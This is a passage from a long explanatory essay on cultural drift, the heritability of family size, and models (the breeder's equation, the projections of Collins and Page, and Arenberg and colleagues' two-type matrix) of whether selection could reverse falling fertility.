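If selection removes half the distance in each generation, the culture's typical distance is about 1.2 times the size of one generation's random change. If selection removes 10 per cent, the typical distance is 2.3 times that size, and at 1 per cent it is about 7 times. Doubling the size of the random changes doubles each of these distances. With no selection, the culture can wander without limit. The formula illustrates the logic, but nobody has measured the strength of selection, *s*, or the size of the random changes, *e*, for a real culture.

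Hanson sees falling birth rates as the clearest sign of "our main macro-world culture becoming less adaptive". In The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, he and his host discuss the decline as a symptom of that wider problem. If he is right, better childcare or larger payments to parents would not address the cause.

### Objections to the theory

The evidence for cultural drift is largely falling fertility itself, so drift offers little independent support for a claim about why birth rates fall. Hanson says the idea is most plausible for fertility but also believable for rising mental illness and drug addiction. Those trends are much harder to connect to fitness, and each has other explanations. A stronger test would check whether cultures under less pressure from selection have moved further from adaptive behaviour in many respects, measuring both the pressure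 and the behaviour without using birth rates.

Hanson's explanation may also be unnecessary. If women's wages, schooling and contraception make people want fewer children, fertility would have fallen even with many competing cultures. Hanson can answer that low fertility is maladaptive whatever caused it, and that a culture under strong selection would have resisted those pressures. That would explain the persistence of low fertility better than its start. Kaplan and colleagues date the start of the decline to the beginning of the nineteenth century in France and to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe, well before there was anything like a single global elite culture.

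Drift alone also has no direction, yet fertility has fallen almost everywhere. Random changes in separate cultures should have raised birth rates in some of them. A single world culture would explain why countries move together, but not why their birth rates fall. To explain the fall, Hanson needs something like prestige copying, in which the people others imitate have few children. Some critics argue that selection on culture is as strong as ever, but now favours whatever spreads fastest between people, whether or not those people have children. On that view, culture is adapting very well, but not in ways that help human genes spread. The prediction for birth rates is much the same, but drift could in principle reverse by luck, while ideas that spread at the expense of births would first have to lose out to competing ideas.

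Selection between groups might even favour small families. Colleran lists a theory in which low fertility reduces individuals' fitness but helps the groups that adopt it, because they develop faster, gain resources and attract immigrants. Other societies then copy them. If this is right, competition between cultures has helped to spread low fertility, whereas Hanson's account requires it to do the opposite. The theory would also explain why poorer countries have adopted small families before becoming rich. A group with few children of its own can grow for a long time by recruiting other groups' children, but only while those groups are still having them.

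Another objection is that low fertility is recent, and people may adjust once they have lived with modern conditions for longer. Most countries have been below replacement for a few decades at most. Hanson's reply is that birth-rate differences take centuries to reshape a culture, and by then conditions will have changed many times over. His theory is therefore consistent with the lack of a recovery so far, but nothing likely to happen in the next few decades could count strongly against it.

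Critics also point out that people no longer depend on selection to solve their problems. Scientists developed vaccines without waiting for unvaccinated cultures to die out, and governments can see that birth rates are falling. But noticing the problem has not yet solved it, as Singapore's experience with payments to parents suggests. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that a real solution would mean either restoring the conditions under which selection keeps cultures adaptive or replacing cultural evolution with something else, and that both would require great sacrifices. He tells people who don't care whether their behaviour is adaptive that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who hopes to achieve something through distant descendants needs to have some. This gives only people with such hopes a reason to care about fitness, and it doesn't settle whether adaptive values are better.

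## How strongly does family size pass from parents to children?

Small families leave fewer descendants, but that will raise birth rates again only if people from large families tend to have large families themselves. Let *b* be the number of extra children a woman has, on average, for each extra child her mother had. Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, derives a short formula for what this does to a population:

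rise in average fertility = *b* × *V*/*M*

*M* is the average family size in the mothers' generation and *V* is its variance, the average squared distance of each woman's family size from *M*. The rise is relative to a population in which every woman of the mothers' generation had the same number of children. On the island of the Smalls and the Larges, daughters had exactly as many children as their mothers, so *b* was 1. The average family had two children and every family had one child more or fewer, so *V* was also 1. The formula gives 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, matching the rise from 2.0 to 2.5 in the table.

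Selection stops if either *b* or *V* is zero. Families in rich countries still differ in size, so *V* is not zero. Among the British women in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015), *V*/*M* was about 0.7, higher than on the island. It is harder to determine how large *b* is.

### Mothers, daughters and grandmothers

The British geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published an early estimate in 1930. As Collins and Page report in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, he found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had had. A mother passes on half her genes and a grandmother a quarter, so if genes alone caused the resemblance, heritability would be twice the figure for mothers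 (0.42) and four times the figure for grandmothers (0.44). The two estimates are close, and Fisher put the heritability of fertility at about 0.4.

Fisher's data came from about 2,000 British aristocrats, who pass on estates, schools and social expectations as well as genes. Mills and Tropf (2015), in *The Biodemography of Fertility*, object that education and economic status are fairly stable across generations and also affect how many children people have. So Fisher's 0.21 may measure resemblance well, but 0.4 is closer to an upper limit on the part due to genes.

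Later figures are mostly no higher. Collins and Page cite a 1999 review by the demographer Michael Murphy, which found an average of about 0.2 in societies that had been through the demographic transition, with higher values in recent periods. They call this a heritability, but Murphy was studying the resemblance between parents and children. If his figure is a parent–child correlation, heritability could be as high as 0.4. *How Does Birth Order and Number of Siblings Affect Fertility*, which used Swedish population registers, found a correlation of only 0.10 between the size of the family people grew up in and the number of children they had. The link was stronger for women than for men.

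The correlation roughly equals *b* when family sizes vary about as much in both generations. If *V*/*M* were 0.7 and nothing else changed, fertility would rise in a generation by 0.07 children per woman with the Swedish figure and by 0.15 with Fisher's.

### Separating genes from upbringing

Twins offer a way to divide the resemblance into its causes. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half, while both kinds grow up together. Suppose that the variation in family size has three parts: genes (*A*), shared upbringing (*C*) and everything else (*E*). Identical twins should then have a correlation of *A* + *C*, and fraternal twins one of *A*/2 + *C*. Subtracting and doubling gives the heritability:

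*A* = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

Kohler and Rodgers (2003), in *Education, Fertility, and Heritability*, applied this logic to more than 2,700 pairs of Danish twins born between 1953 and 1962, using birth data from official registers.

| | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability by the simple formula | Heritability in the fitted model | Shared upbringing in the fitted model |
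|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Women | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The formula works well for the men. Among the women, identical twins were more than twice as alike as fraternal ones, so the formula gives shared upbringing an impossible negative value, 0.38 − 0.44 = −0.06. Kohler and Rodgers suggest that some genes may affect fertility only in combination. Identical twins share every such combination, but a mother passes on only one of her two copies of each gene, which breaks up many combinations. If that is the explanation, the twin figure for women overstates how much daughters inherit from their mothers, and so how strongly fertility would respond to selection.

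In both sexes, "everything else" accounts for more than 60 per cent of the variation in family size. It includes illness, jobs, luck, errors in the data and, most importantly, the partner, who usually grew up in a different family and has their own views about children.

Twin studies also depend on families and friends not treating identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect fertility. Researchers have tested this for other traits by studying twins whose families were wrong about which type they were, and found that how similar the twins were usually depended on their actual type. The method also leaves out only children, who come from the smallest families. The tendency to have fraternal twins is partly genetic, so fraternal twins may carry more genes for high fertility than other people. These problems probably matter less than they might, since Danish twins have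 had almost the same number of children as other Danes.

### One population at one time

A heritability of 0.35 means that genetic differences account for 35 per cent of the variation in family size between people, not that genes are responsible for 35 per cent of a woman's children. This share can change even when people's genes don't. Suppose that genetic differences contribute 0.5 to a variance of 2.0, so that heritability is 25 per cent. If living conditions become more equal and the rest of the variance falls from 1.5 to 0.5, heritability doubles to 50 per cent.

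In the best-known case, Kohler, Rodgers and the epidemiologist Kaare Christensen reported in 1999 that the heritability of women's fertility among Danish twins rose from near zero before the demographic transition to between 0.4 and 0.5 during it. It then fell back towards zero and rose again among women born from the 1950s onwards. The heritability of men's fertility changed much less.

The American sociologist Richard Udry had predicted something like this in 1996. Where custom dictates when people marry and couples have little control over births, a woman who would prefer six children and one who would prefer none may end up with similar families. Once they can choose, their inherited inclinations begin to show. Evidence from other places fits his idea:

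- In the Dutch province of Zeeland, a study of 100,000 pairs of siblings born between 1810 and 1870 found that heritability rose during the transition, especially among women in towns and in places with a liberal religious climate.
- Among British twins, the heritability of a woman's age at first birth was about 0.4 for those who started families in the freer 1950s and 1960s, but low for those who did so at the end of the Second World War or in the economic crises of the 1970s and 1980s.
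- In Kohler and Rodgers's Danish data, each extra year of primary or secondary schooling went with a correlation about 0.05 higher between identical twin sisters, and with almost no change between fraternal ones.

Udry's idea also answers the old objection that fertility should have a heritability of about zero. Many researchers expected this because selection should remove genetic differences in any trait closely tied to reproduction, as the variants that lead to more children displace the others. Before the transition, heritability apparently was about zero. But Collins and Page argue that under new conditions, such as effective contraception, genetic differences that previously had no effect on family size begin to affect it. Selection on a taste for children may therefore have begun only when people could act on it.

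Today's estimates may therefore not apply to future generations. Collins and Page's projection holds heritability constant for several generations, but heritability was not stable in the Danish record.

### What measured DNA shows

Since about 2010, researchers have been able to estimate heritability without twins, by comparing the DNA of strangers. Some pairs of strangers are by chance slightly more alike genetically than others. If those pairs also have slightly more similar numbers of children, genes are probably part of the reason, since strangers did not grow up in the same home. Tropf and colleagues compared about a million common genetic variants in 6,758 British and Dutch women. The variants explained 10 per cent of the variation in number of children and 15 per cent in age at first birth.

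Twin studies have estimated that genetic differences explain between 24 and 43 per cent of the variation in how many children women have. Several things could explain why the DNA-based estimate is lower. The DNA method detects only the effects of common variants, or of others that tend to be inherited with them, so it misses much of the influence of rare ones. It also leaves out the effects of genes that work only in combination, which can inflate twin estimates. Finally, the DNA sample combined two countries and several decades of births, which would blur genetic effects if different genes matter in different conditions, as the swings in Danish estimates suggest.

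The gap may also be smaller than it looks. The estimate of 10 per cent for number of children has a standard error of 5, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from almost zero to 20 per cent. Better data have already raised the estimate for age at first birth. *Complex genetics of female fertility*, a 2018 review, gives 29 per cent, with a standard error of only 1.5, from the UK Biobank, a very large British health study. That is close to the twin estimates. The figure for number of children may not rise as far, because a woman's final family size also depends on everything that happens after her first birth.

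Other studies look for the particular variants involved. Researchers test variants across the genome one at a time, and accept a link only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tests. Vogl reports that a 2016 search by Nicola Barban and colleagues found variants associated with age at first birth and number of children, at 12 places in the genome according to its title. The 2018 review also links variants in a gene for an oestrogen receptor to age at first sex, age at first birth and number of children. Such searches confirm that DNA has some influence on family size, but they are a poor measure of how much, because when thousands of variants each have a tiny effect, few pass so strict a test.

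Estimates also depend on who is in the sample. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, a 2023 review, points out that studies of young people miss the children they will have later, while studies of people over 50 miss parents who have already died. It recommends following successive generations, which few genetic studies have done.

### Forty developing countries

Vogl measured *b* directly in places where fertility was still falling. He used 82 surveys from 40 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, in which women had listed their own children and their mothers' other children. This let him compare family sizes across two generations without separate records for the older one.

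Among women born in the 1940s and 1950s, those from large families often had no more children than other women, and in some countries they had fewer. The link between a woman's number of siblings and her number of children strengthened in later cohorts. In Bolivia, for example, the two were unrelated for women born between 1945 and 1954, counting children born by age 25. For women born between 1975 and 1983, each additional sibling was associated with 0.08 more children by that age.

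Vogl attributes this to schooling. Before fertility began to fall, better-off parents had more children than poor ones. In a hypothetical example, a prosperous farmer's wife has eight children and a labourer's wife has five. When schools open, the farmer's daughters attend and have three children each, while the labourer's daughters stay at home and have six. For that one generation, women from the larger family have fewer children. Afterwards the poor have more children in both generations, so girls from large families tend to get less schooling, and the link between mothers' and daughters' family sizes becomes positive. In Bolivia, such changes account for more than half of the increase in *b*.

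Differences in family size in the previous generation had a small effect on birth rates. In populations whose total fertility rate had dropped below three, they raised the rate by 4 per cent on average. At a rate of 2.5, that is about 0.1 children per woman, while the world's rate has fallen by more than 2.5 since 1950. The largest effects were between 6 and 10 per cent. In the oldest Bolivian cohort the effect was slightly negative, so selection at first helped fertility to fall. Vogl concludes that changes in the mix of families slow the decline a little but do not drive it.

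These figures describe one generation of selection during very rapid change, and a rise of 4 per cent could accumulate if it recurred. Vogl also counted only the children women had by age 25, because many of the women were still young. In the cohorts old enough to check, the link between generations at age 25 was a good guide to the link at 45. That may not hold in countries where most women now have their first child around 30.

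### What parents hand on

Family size passes from parents to children mostly through other inherited things that affect it, and biological capacity seems to be a minor one. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related* (2019) notes that researchers have found no inheritance of the ability to conceive in populations without contraception, where it should have been clearest.

Wanting children is a stronger candidate. Collins and Page cite an American study that estimated the heritability of desired, ideal and expected family size at 0.24 to 0.76. Among Danish twins, the age at which people first tried to have a child had a heritability of 0.35 for men and 0.52 for women. Mills and Tropf treat this as key evidence that genes influence family size partly through conscious decisions. But only about a tenth of the genetic variation in number of children overlapped with the genetic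 variation in age at first trying, so most of the genetic influence must work in some other way. One possibility is personality, where Collins and Page mention conscientiousness, which might make people more careful with contraception, and the ability to gain the resources that attract a partner.

Studies also generally find a positive correlation between parents' and children's ages at first birth, according to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* (2013). Tropf and colleagues found that genes associated with a later first birth were also associated with fewer children (genetic correlation −0.62). In the British data, the genes that affect age at first sex overlap heavily with those that affect age at first birth. A tendency to find a partner young could therefore raise fertility even in people who don't especially want a large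 family.

Parents also teach their children, and in many families this includes religious expectations about marriage and family size. The formula for the rise in fertility is the same whether family size is passed on by teaching or by genes. An adopted girl who learns from her adoptive mother that four children is a normal number, and later has four, adds as much to *b* as a biological daughter would. Selection on family size requires only that children resemble the people who brought them up, so a parent–child correlation can be more useful here than a heritability estimate.

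How long the resemblance lasts depends on its source. A daughter who leaves her parents' church may give up its customs but keeps her genes. If she marries someone with an average genetic tendency to have children, her children will inherit, on average, half of whatever is unusual in her own tendency. Customs can survive undiluted for centuries if the community keeps its young people, but can disappear within a generation if it doesn't. Resemblance that comes from schooling or poverty will weaken once everyone goes to school, even if parents pass on everything else.

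In Kohler and Rodgers's model of Danish twins, shared upbringing explained only 2 per cent of the variation in family size among women and 5 per cent among men, although the margins of error run up to 10 and 20 per cent. These are averages for a whole country. If one family in a hundred successfully brings its children up to have seven children each, the effect on the national variance is modest, and almost none of the twins in a typical sample will come from such a home. We can therefore learn little from a national twin study about how well a small, strict community passes on large families, which has to be measured inside the community itself.

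## Can selection outrun the forces that lower fertility?

Women from large families tend to have slightly more children than other women, and large families supply more of the next generation. Selection therefore pushes birth rates up a little in every generation. So far, schooling, wages, television and the example of admired strangers have pushed them down by more.

In some models of selection, fertility recovers within a few generations, while in others it may never recover. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about how often children of large families choose to have small ones, and about how often new reasons for having few children appear.

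### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders use a short equation to predict how much a herd will change when they breed from only some of its animals:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*R*, the response, is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. *S*, the selection differential, is the gap between the average of the animals that become parents, weighted by their number of offspring, and the average of the whole herd. *h*² is the trait's heritability. The square is part of the symbol, although Robert VerBruggen, in the Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?*, tells readers to square the heritability. Squaring a heritability of 0.3 would give 0.09 and wrongly cut the predicted change by 70%.

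For family size, *S* is the average number of children in a child's family minus the average number per woman. If three women have one, two and three children, the average is two per woman. Of the six children, one grows up in a family of one, two in a family of two and three in a family of three, so the average child's family has (1 + 4 + 9)/6 = 2.33 children. *S* is 0.33, and with a heritability of 0.3 the next generation would average 2.1 children each.

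Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that would result if births were distributed among women at random. With an average of two children, about 14 per cent of women would have none, 27 per cent one, 27 per cent two, 18 per cent three and 14 per cent four or more. By Vogl's formula, the average child's family has *M* + *V*/*M* children. The mean *M* and the variance *V* are equal in a Poisson distribution, so the average child's family has exactly one more child than the average woman has. *S* is therefore 1 at any level of fertility. With a heritability of 0.3, selection adds 0.3 children per woman in each generation, whether fertility starts at 1.2 or 3.

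This is probably generous, because the variance measured among British women and the measured link between parents' and children's family sizes give a gain of only about 0.07 to 0.15 children per generation.

This selection is visible in population records. Collins and Page cite a Danish study of people born in 1968 and 1969. The 8.8 per cent who had at least four siblings accounted for 15.1 per cent of the children born to the group by the end of 1994. The group was then only about 26, and people from large families may start having children earlier, so the final difference could be smaller.

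### Projections to 2100

Collins and Page change one part of the UN's projection method. In the UN's version, a country's fertility falls until the country completes its demographic transition, then fluctuates around a long-run average estimated from the 21 countries that had already reached this stage. Collins and Page replace that average with the breeder's equation. They count six five-year steps to a generation, so a gain of 0.3 children per woman per generation becomes 0.05 per step.

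| | UN method | With heritability of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility rate, 2095–2100 | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility rate, 2095–2100 | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility rate, 2095–2100 | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population, 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population, 2100 | 660 million | 800 million |

The European figure implies a starting point of about 1.6, since fertility rises by 0.05 in each of the seventeen five-year steps between 2010–15 and 2095–2100, or 0.85 in total. The projection for Africa hardly changes, because most African countries have yet to complete the transition and selection has no effect in the model until they do. The chance that world population stops growing this century drops below 5 per cent.

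Higher fertility does little to ease the burden of an ageing population in these projections. Europe would have 2.0 people of working age for each person over 65 in 2100, compared with 1.7 under the UN method and 3.5 in 2015. If children also count as dependants, the ratio in 2100 is 1.0 under both methods.

Collins and Page state that the projection assumes no new change in living conditions or way of life will lower fertility further. They accept that such changes may come, for example virtual reality attractive enough to alter how people spend time together. But they think people may be growing used to modern life. In rich countries, nearly all children survive, contraception gives people almost complete control over births, and women are nearly as likely as men to have jobs, so these changes have little further to go. The families that kept having children through all of them are a growing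 share of the population, so only a different kind of influence would affect them.

### The forecasts so far

Collins and Richards (2012) used the same logic in an earlier paper, *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, so there has been more time to test its predictions. They treated the demographic transition as a shock that some people were genetically better able to resist, and drew on a calculation that Ronald Fisher made in 1930. If 3 per cent of a population have twice as many children as the other 97 per cent, and their children inherit the tendency in full, the two groups are about equal in size after five generations, because 0.03 × 2<sup>5</sup> = 0.96.

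In one of three models, a single gene decides whether the shock affects a woman. Fertility is 3.6 children per woman before the shock and 1.8 after it. If the resistant variant is dominant, so that one copy is enough, and 1 per cent of women start out resistant, fertility passes replacement within seven generations. If 40 per cent start out resistant, it does so in the first generation. A recessive variant, which works only in people with two copies, spreads far more slowly from a rare start, and fertility takes 19 generations to pass replacement. Another model uses the breeder's equation, and fertility rises from 1.8 to above replacement within two generations, even with a heritability of only 0.2.

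Collins and Richards wrote that "only the timing of the recovery in fertility is in serious question". In the models, fertility is certain to recover because the shock happens once and never affects the resistant women.

Collins and Richards also proposed that a rise in developed countries' fertility, from 1.56 in the late 1990s to 1.66 in 2005–10, was the beginning of a broad return to above-replacement levels. This was the same temporary rise that had disappeared from Gaddy's data by 2018. They had noted, however, that repeated shocks had evidently delayed a recovery in the past and might do so again.

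The 2019 projection has been no more accurate so far. At 0.05 per step, Europe's fertility rate should have risen from about 1.6 in 2010–15 to about 1.7 in 2020–25. The European Union's rate was 1.34 in 2024. The EU is only part of Europe, and some of the missing births may just be delayed. But a shortfall of 0.36 is more than selection would add in a generation, even at the strength Collins and Page assume. The UN method also projected a rise in European fertility, so leaving out selection would not have made the forecast accurate.

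World fertility is also falling faster than the model projected. According to *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the projected world rate falls until about 2060, then rises to 2.21 by 2100. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick put the 2026 rate at 2.19 at most, which is already below the 2100 figure.

A few years of falling births can't refute a claim about the next eighty, but they do bear on the assumption that the influences lowering fertility had already had their full effect. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) make a broader criticism of Collins and Page's model in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. In the model, fertility always rises once a country has completed the demographic transition, whereas in developed countries it has fallen over the past half-century. Arenberg and colleagues trace the problem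 to the model's structure, in which one generation's fertility depends only on the previous generation's. The model doesn't include how many children people want, so it can't represent a fall in that number.

### Hanson's doubt and a reply

Hanson also expects selection to restore large families eventually, but he doubts that it will do so soon. In the same Overcoming Bias post, he calls it suspicious that people expect selection to take effect just now, when nobody saw it reverse the centuries of decline in ancient Greece and Rome or the falling fertility of the last few centuries.

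The ancient cases are weak evidence, because an empire can decline for many reasons and nobody has fertility rates for Rome that could show whether selection was at work. The evidence from recent centuries is better, though the Danish twin studies partly answer it. If inherited differences in family size only appeared once couples could control births, selection has had perhaps four or five generations to work, and for much of that time schooling, new jobs for women and better contraception were all spreading at once.

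One of the 2019 paper's two authors replied beneath the post, conceding that it is fair to ask whether fertility will climb back above replacement and that researchers should study how culture and heritability interact. The author describes heritability, which UN projections leave out, as a force acting against the decline, and argues that anyone who expects a long decline for cultural reasons has to explain how culture can keep cancelling an effect that accumulates.

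If selection adds 0.3 children per woman in each generation, it would take less than two generations to offset a single cultural change that removes 0.5 children. To hold fertility down permanently, cultural change would have to remove another 0.3 in every generation. It has lowered fertility faster than that in the past, with a fall of about three children over roughly four generations in the industrial countries. But a rate of about 1.5 can't fall by three more, so the decline must slow. Selection would then have a better chance of outpacing it, provided that the gains last from one generation to the next.

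### New ways of life

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, built a model in which culture can keep lowering fertility. People inherit from their parents a preference for a way of life with many children or one with few. They can adopt the life they prefer only if at least one person in a randomly chosen group of role models already leads it. A woman who would prefer a small family has a large one if none of her role models has a small family.

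At the start of the simulation, nearly everyone has a large family, but 80 per cent would prefer a small one, a figure the researchers chose rather than measured. Once a few people adopt a low-fertility way of life, others can copy them, and average fertility drops quickly, much as it did in the demographic transition. The people who still have many children are those who prefer to, and they pass that preference on to more children than others do. Over the simulation's 25 generations, fertility stops falling and then keeps rising.

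An invented example shows how fast fertility could recover. Suppose everyone can live as they prefer, and 80 per cent of women have 1.5 children while 20 per cent have three, for an average of 1.8. If daughters share their mothers' preferences, the share who have three rises to a third, a half and then two-thirds over the next three generations, and the average rises to 2.0, 2.25 and 2.5. But if a new way of life with 1.5 children appears in the fourth generation and attracts 70 per cent of the women who would have had three, the share with three falls back to a fifth and the average to 1.8. If something similar happens every three generations, fertility never rises above 2.25. If it happens every generation, the new way of life needs to attract only 40 per cent of those women to keep the average at 1.8.

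The Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014) describes a second model, in which Kolk and colleagues explored this possibility. In this model, people can take up a way of life that nobody around them leads, and some have preferences that differ from their parents'. Fertility again falls and then rises, but does not return to its original level. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility can persist if new low-fertility ways of life keep appearing quickly. Both models leave out governments, mass media and limits on resources, and assume that generations do not overlap.

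The invented example assumes that women who resisted one low-fertility way of life have no special resistance to the next. Collins and Page hold the opposite view, that people who kept having children despite careers and contraception will mostly resist later influences too. Selection can outrun these influences if resistance is general, because each new one affects fewer people, but it has to start again each time if resistance is specific to one influence.

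Evidence on religious American women suggests that resistance to some of the forces that lower fertility does not extend very far to others. Arenberg and colleagues report that women who attended religious services had more children than women who didn't, in both the 1940s and 1970s birth cohorts. But between those cohorts, completed fertility fell by about 20 per cent among attenders and non-attenders alike. Attendance is a loose measure of religious commitment, however, and a stricter community might give a different result.

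The years since 2014 hardly test this theory. Fertility has kept falling, which fits the version in which new ways of life keep appearing, and the shifting priorities that Kearney and Levine describe could be one of them. But nobody has a way to count them in advance. If researchers identify a new way of life only after births have dropped, every decline will seem to confirm the theory. A recovery over several generations, with no obvious fall in the number of new alternatives to parenthood, would count against it.

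Imitation might also hold fertility down without any new ways of life. Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, compare people who have children fast with people who have them slowly. Slow reproducers have more wealth or status and so attract more imitators. The death rate, *d*, decides which group wins. Slow reproduction takes over completely when

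*d* < *r<sub>s</sub>* / (1 + (*r<sub>f</sub>* − *r<sub>s</sub>*)/*β*)

where *r<sub>f</sub>* and *r<sub>s</sub>* are the birth rates of the fast and slow groups when there is plenty of room, and *β* is the strength of the bias in imitation. Suppose the birth rates are 5 and 4 per cent a year and *β* is 1 per cent. The slow group takes over if fewer than 2 per cent of people die each year. The fast group takes over above 2.5 per cent, a limit that comes from putting *r<sub>f</sub>* in place of *r<sub>s</sub>* at the top of the fraction. Between the two, both groups persist.

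Deaths matter because the model's population has limited room, so births mostly replace people who have died. When people live longer, fewer places open up and the fast group's advantage in births takes effect more slowly, while imitation continues at the same speed. This would explain why death rates fell before birth rates did. When Wodarz and colleagues let the birth rate itself evolve through slightly inaccurate copying, it fell below replacement at low enough death rates.

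The result holds when the room for people grows in steps, but not when the population grows exponentially. It is unclear how well crowding describes rich countries that are running short of young people. The result also depends on the people whom others imitate having few children, which may no longer be true in France and Germany.

### When daughters leave

Arenberg and colleagues show that selection can fail without crowding or any new way of life. All it takes is for enough children of large families to choose small ones. They divide women into a high-fertility and a low-fertility type and count only daughters, so one daughter per woman is replacement. Four numbers describe this world: how many daughters each type has (*F<sub>H</sub>* and *F<sub>L</sub>*), and the share of each type's daughters who stay the same type as their mothers (*p<sub>H</sub>* and *p<sub>L</sub>*). The number of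 women of each type in the next generation is

*H*<sub>next</sub> = *p<sub>H</sub>F<sub>H</sub>* × *H* + (1 − *p<sub>L</sub>*)*F<sub>L</sub>* × *L*

*L*<sub>next</sub> = (1 − *p<sub>H</sub>*)*F<sub>H</sub>* × *H* + *p<sub>L</sub>F<sub>L</sub>* × *L*

The four coefficients form a two-by-two matrix. In the paper's example, high-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters, 80 per cent of whom stay in the high-fertility group. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, 75 per cent of whom stay in the low-fertility group. Counting sons as well, the two groups average about 2.5 and 0.7 children.

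| Daughters who become | Per high-fertility woman | Per low-fertility woman |
|---|---|---|
| High-fertility | 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 | 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.0825 |
| Low-fertility | 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 | 0.75 × 0.33 = 0.2475 |

Whatever the starting mix, such a population settles down to growing or shrinking by a constant factor per generation, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. For a two-by-two matrix this is

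*λ* = (*T* + √(*T*² − 4*D*))/2

*T* is the sum of the top-left and bottom-right entries, 0.96 + 0.2475 = 1.2075. *D* is their product minus the product of the other two entries, 0.2376 − 0.0198 = 0.2178. The formula gives *λ* = 0.987, so the population shrinks by about 1.3 per cent each generation. If 85 per cent of high-fertility women's daughters are also high-fertility, the left-hand column becomes 1.02 and 0.18, *λ* rises to 1.039 and the population grows.

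The difference is hard to see at first. The next table follows 1,000 women, of whom 200 are the high-fertility type at the start.

| Generation | Women, 80% kept | Daughters per woman, 80% kept | Women, 85% kept | Daughters per woman, 85% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 504 | 0.78 | 504 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 391 | 0.93 | 401 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 362 | 0.97 | 389 | 1.02 |
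| 5 | 352 | 0.98 | 397 | 1.04 |

In both cases fertility nearly doubles within three generations, which could easily look as if selection were restoring population growth. With 80 per cent kept, however, fertility then levels off just short of replacement, even though about three-quarters of women are by then the high-fertility type.

Mothers and daughters in this shrinking world also resemble each other strongly in fertility. A high-fertility woman's daughter has an 80 per cent chance of having high fertility herself, compared with 25 per cent for a low-fertility woman's daughter. The measure *b* from Vogl's formula is therefore 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55, more than twice Fisher's estimate for real mothers and daughters. Arenberg and colleagues say the key error in this debate is to infer population growth from such a resemblance and the existence of a high-fertility group.

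The breeder's equation and the two-type model give different answers because they make different assumptions about children who don't take after their parents. Under the equation, these children's family size falls back towards the population average, which has itself risen a little, so each generation keeps the gains of the last. In the two-type model, a daughter who leaves the high-fertility group fully adopts the low-fertility way of life, which never changes. The equation suits a tendency that comes from many genes of small effect, while the two-type model better describes customs that a person either keeps or abandons. Arenberg and colleagues point out that assuming a fixed share of children take after their parents is too simple for genes, whose transmission also depends on whom people marry. They therefore added versions in which the shares change over time or depend on how common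 each type is, including one with two sexes and matching between partners. The population can shrink in those versions too.

### How many daughters must stay

If nobody moves from the low-fertility type to the high one, the condition for growth is simple:

*p<sub>H</sub>* × *F<sub>H</sub>* > 1

A group grows only if its retention rate multiplied by the number of daughters per woman exceeds one. In the example, 0.8 × 1.2 is 0.96, so the group shrinks. It would have to retain 83.3 per cent of its daughters to stay the same size. On the island of the Smalls and the Larges, the number of Larges stayed constant when a third of their daughters switched, because 2/3 × 1.5 = 1.

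Recruits from outside make the condition easier to meet. When some low-fertility women's daughters do switch, the population grows only if

*p<sub>H</sub>F<sub>H</sub>* > (1 − *F<sub>H</sub>F<sub>L</sub>* + *F<sub>L</sub>*(*F<sub>H</sub>* − 1)*p<sub>L</sub>*)/(1 − *F<sub>L</sub>*)

With the example's numbers, the right-hand side is 0.975 and the break-even retention is 81.3 per cent. Even when a quarter of low-fertility women's daughters switch, the break-even retention falls by only two percentage points, because those women have so few daughters.

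The condition also fails if high-fertility women stop having enough children. Arenberg and colleagues think this likely because of what has happened to high-fertility groups so far. They used the Demographic and Health Surveys, household surveys conducted mainly in developing countries, to compare women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 countries, which have nearly 45 per cent of the world's people and 60 per cent of its births. In 46 of these countries, younger cohorts had fewer children by age 30 than older ones. Delayed childbearing could produce the same pattern, but the researchers also found a decline at later ages among the cohorts old enough to check.

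They then divided Indian women into 16 groups by region (north or south), residence (rural or urban), religion (Muslim or not) and schooling (some or none). Fertility fell in every group, including those where it had been highest.

This evidence counts strongly against the idea that high fertility in a large population is stable, but less strongly against selection within a population. Rural Muslim women in northern India without schooling are a survey category, and belonging to it doesn't show that a woman inherited a wish for many children. Groups that might resist the decline, such as small religious communities, would barely show up in these surveys. A downward trend also doesn't show where fertility will end up, although Arenberg and colleagues are right that nothing in the data suggests it will stop falling above replacement.

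Events since 2022 fit the account given by Arenberg and colleagues. Fertility in India is now below replacement, and in Mexico, Turkey and Colombia it is far lower. But these are national averages, so they don't show whether some families in those countries are still having many children. Arenberg and colleagues forecast no dates, so they are harder to prove wrong than Collins and Page. They claim only that long-term decline is plausible, and that high-fertility groups could still prevent it if enough of their children stay in the group.

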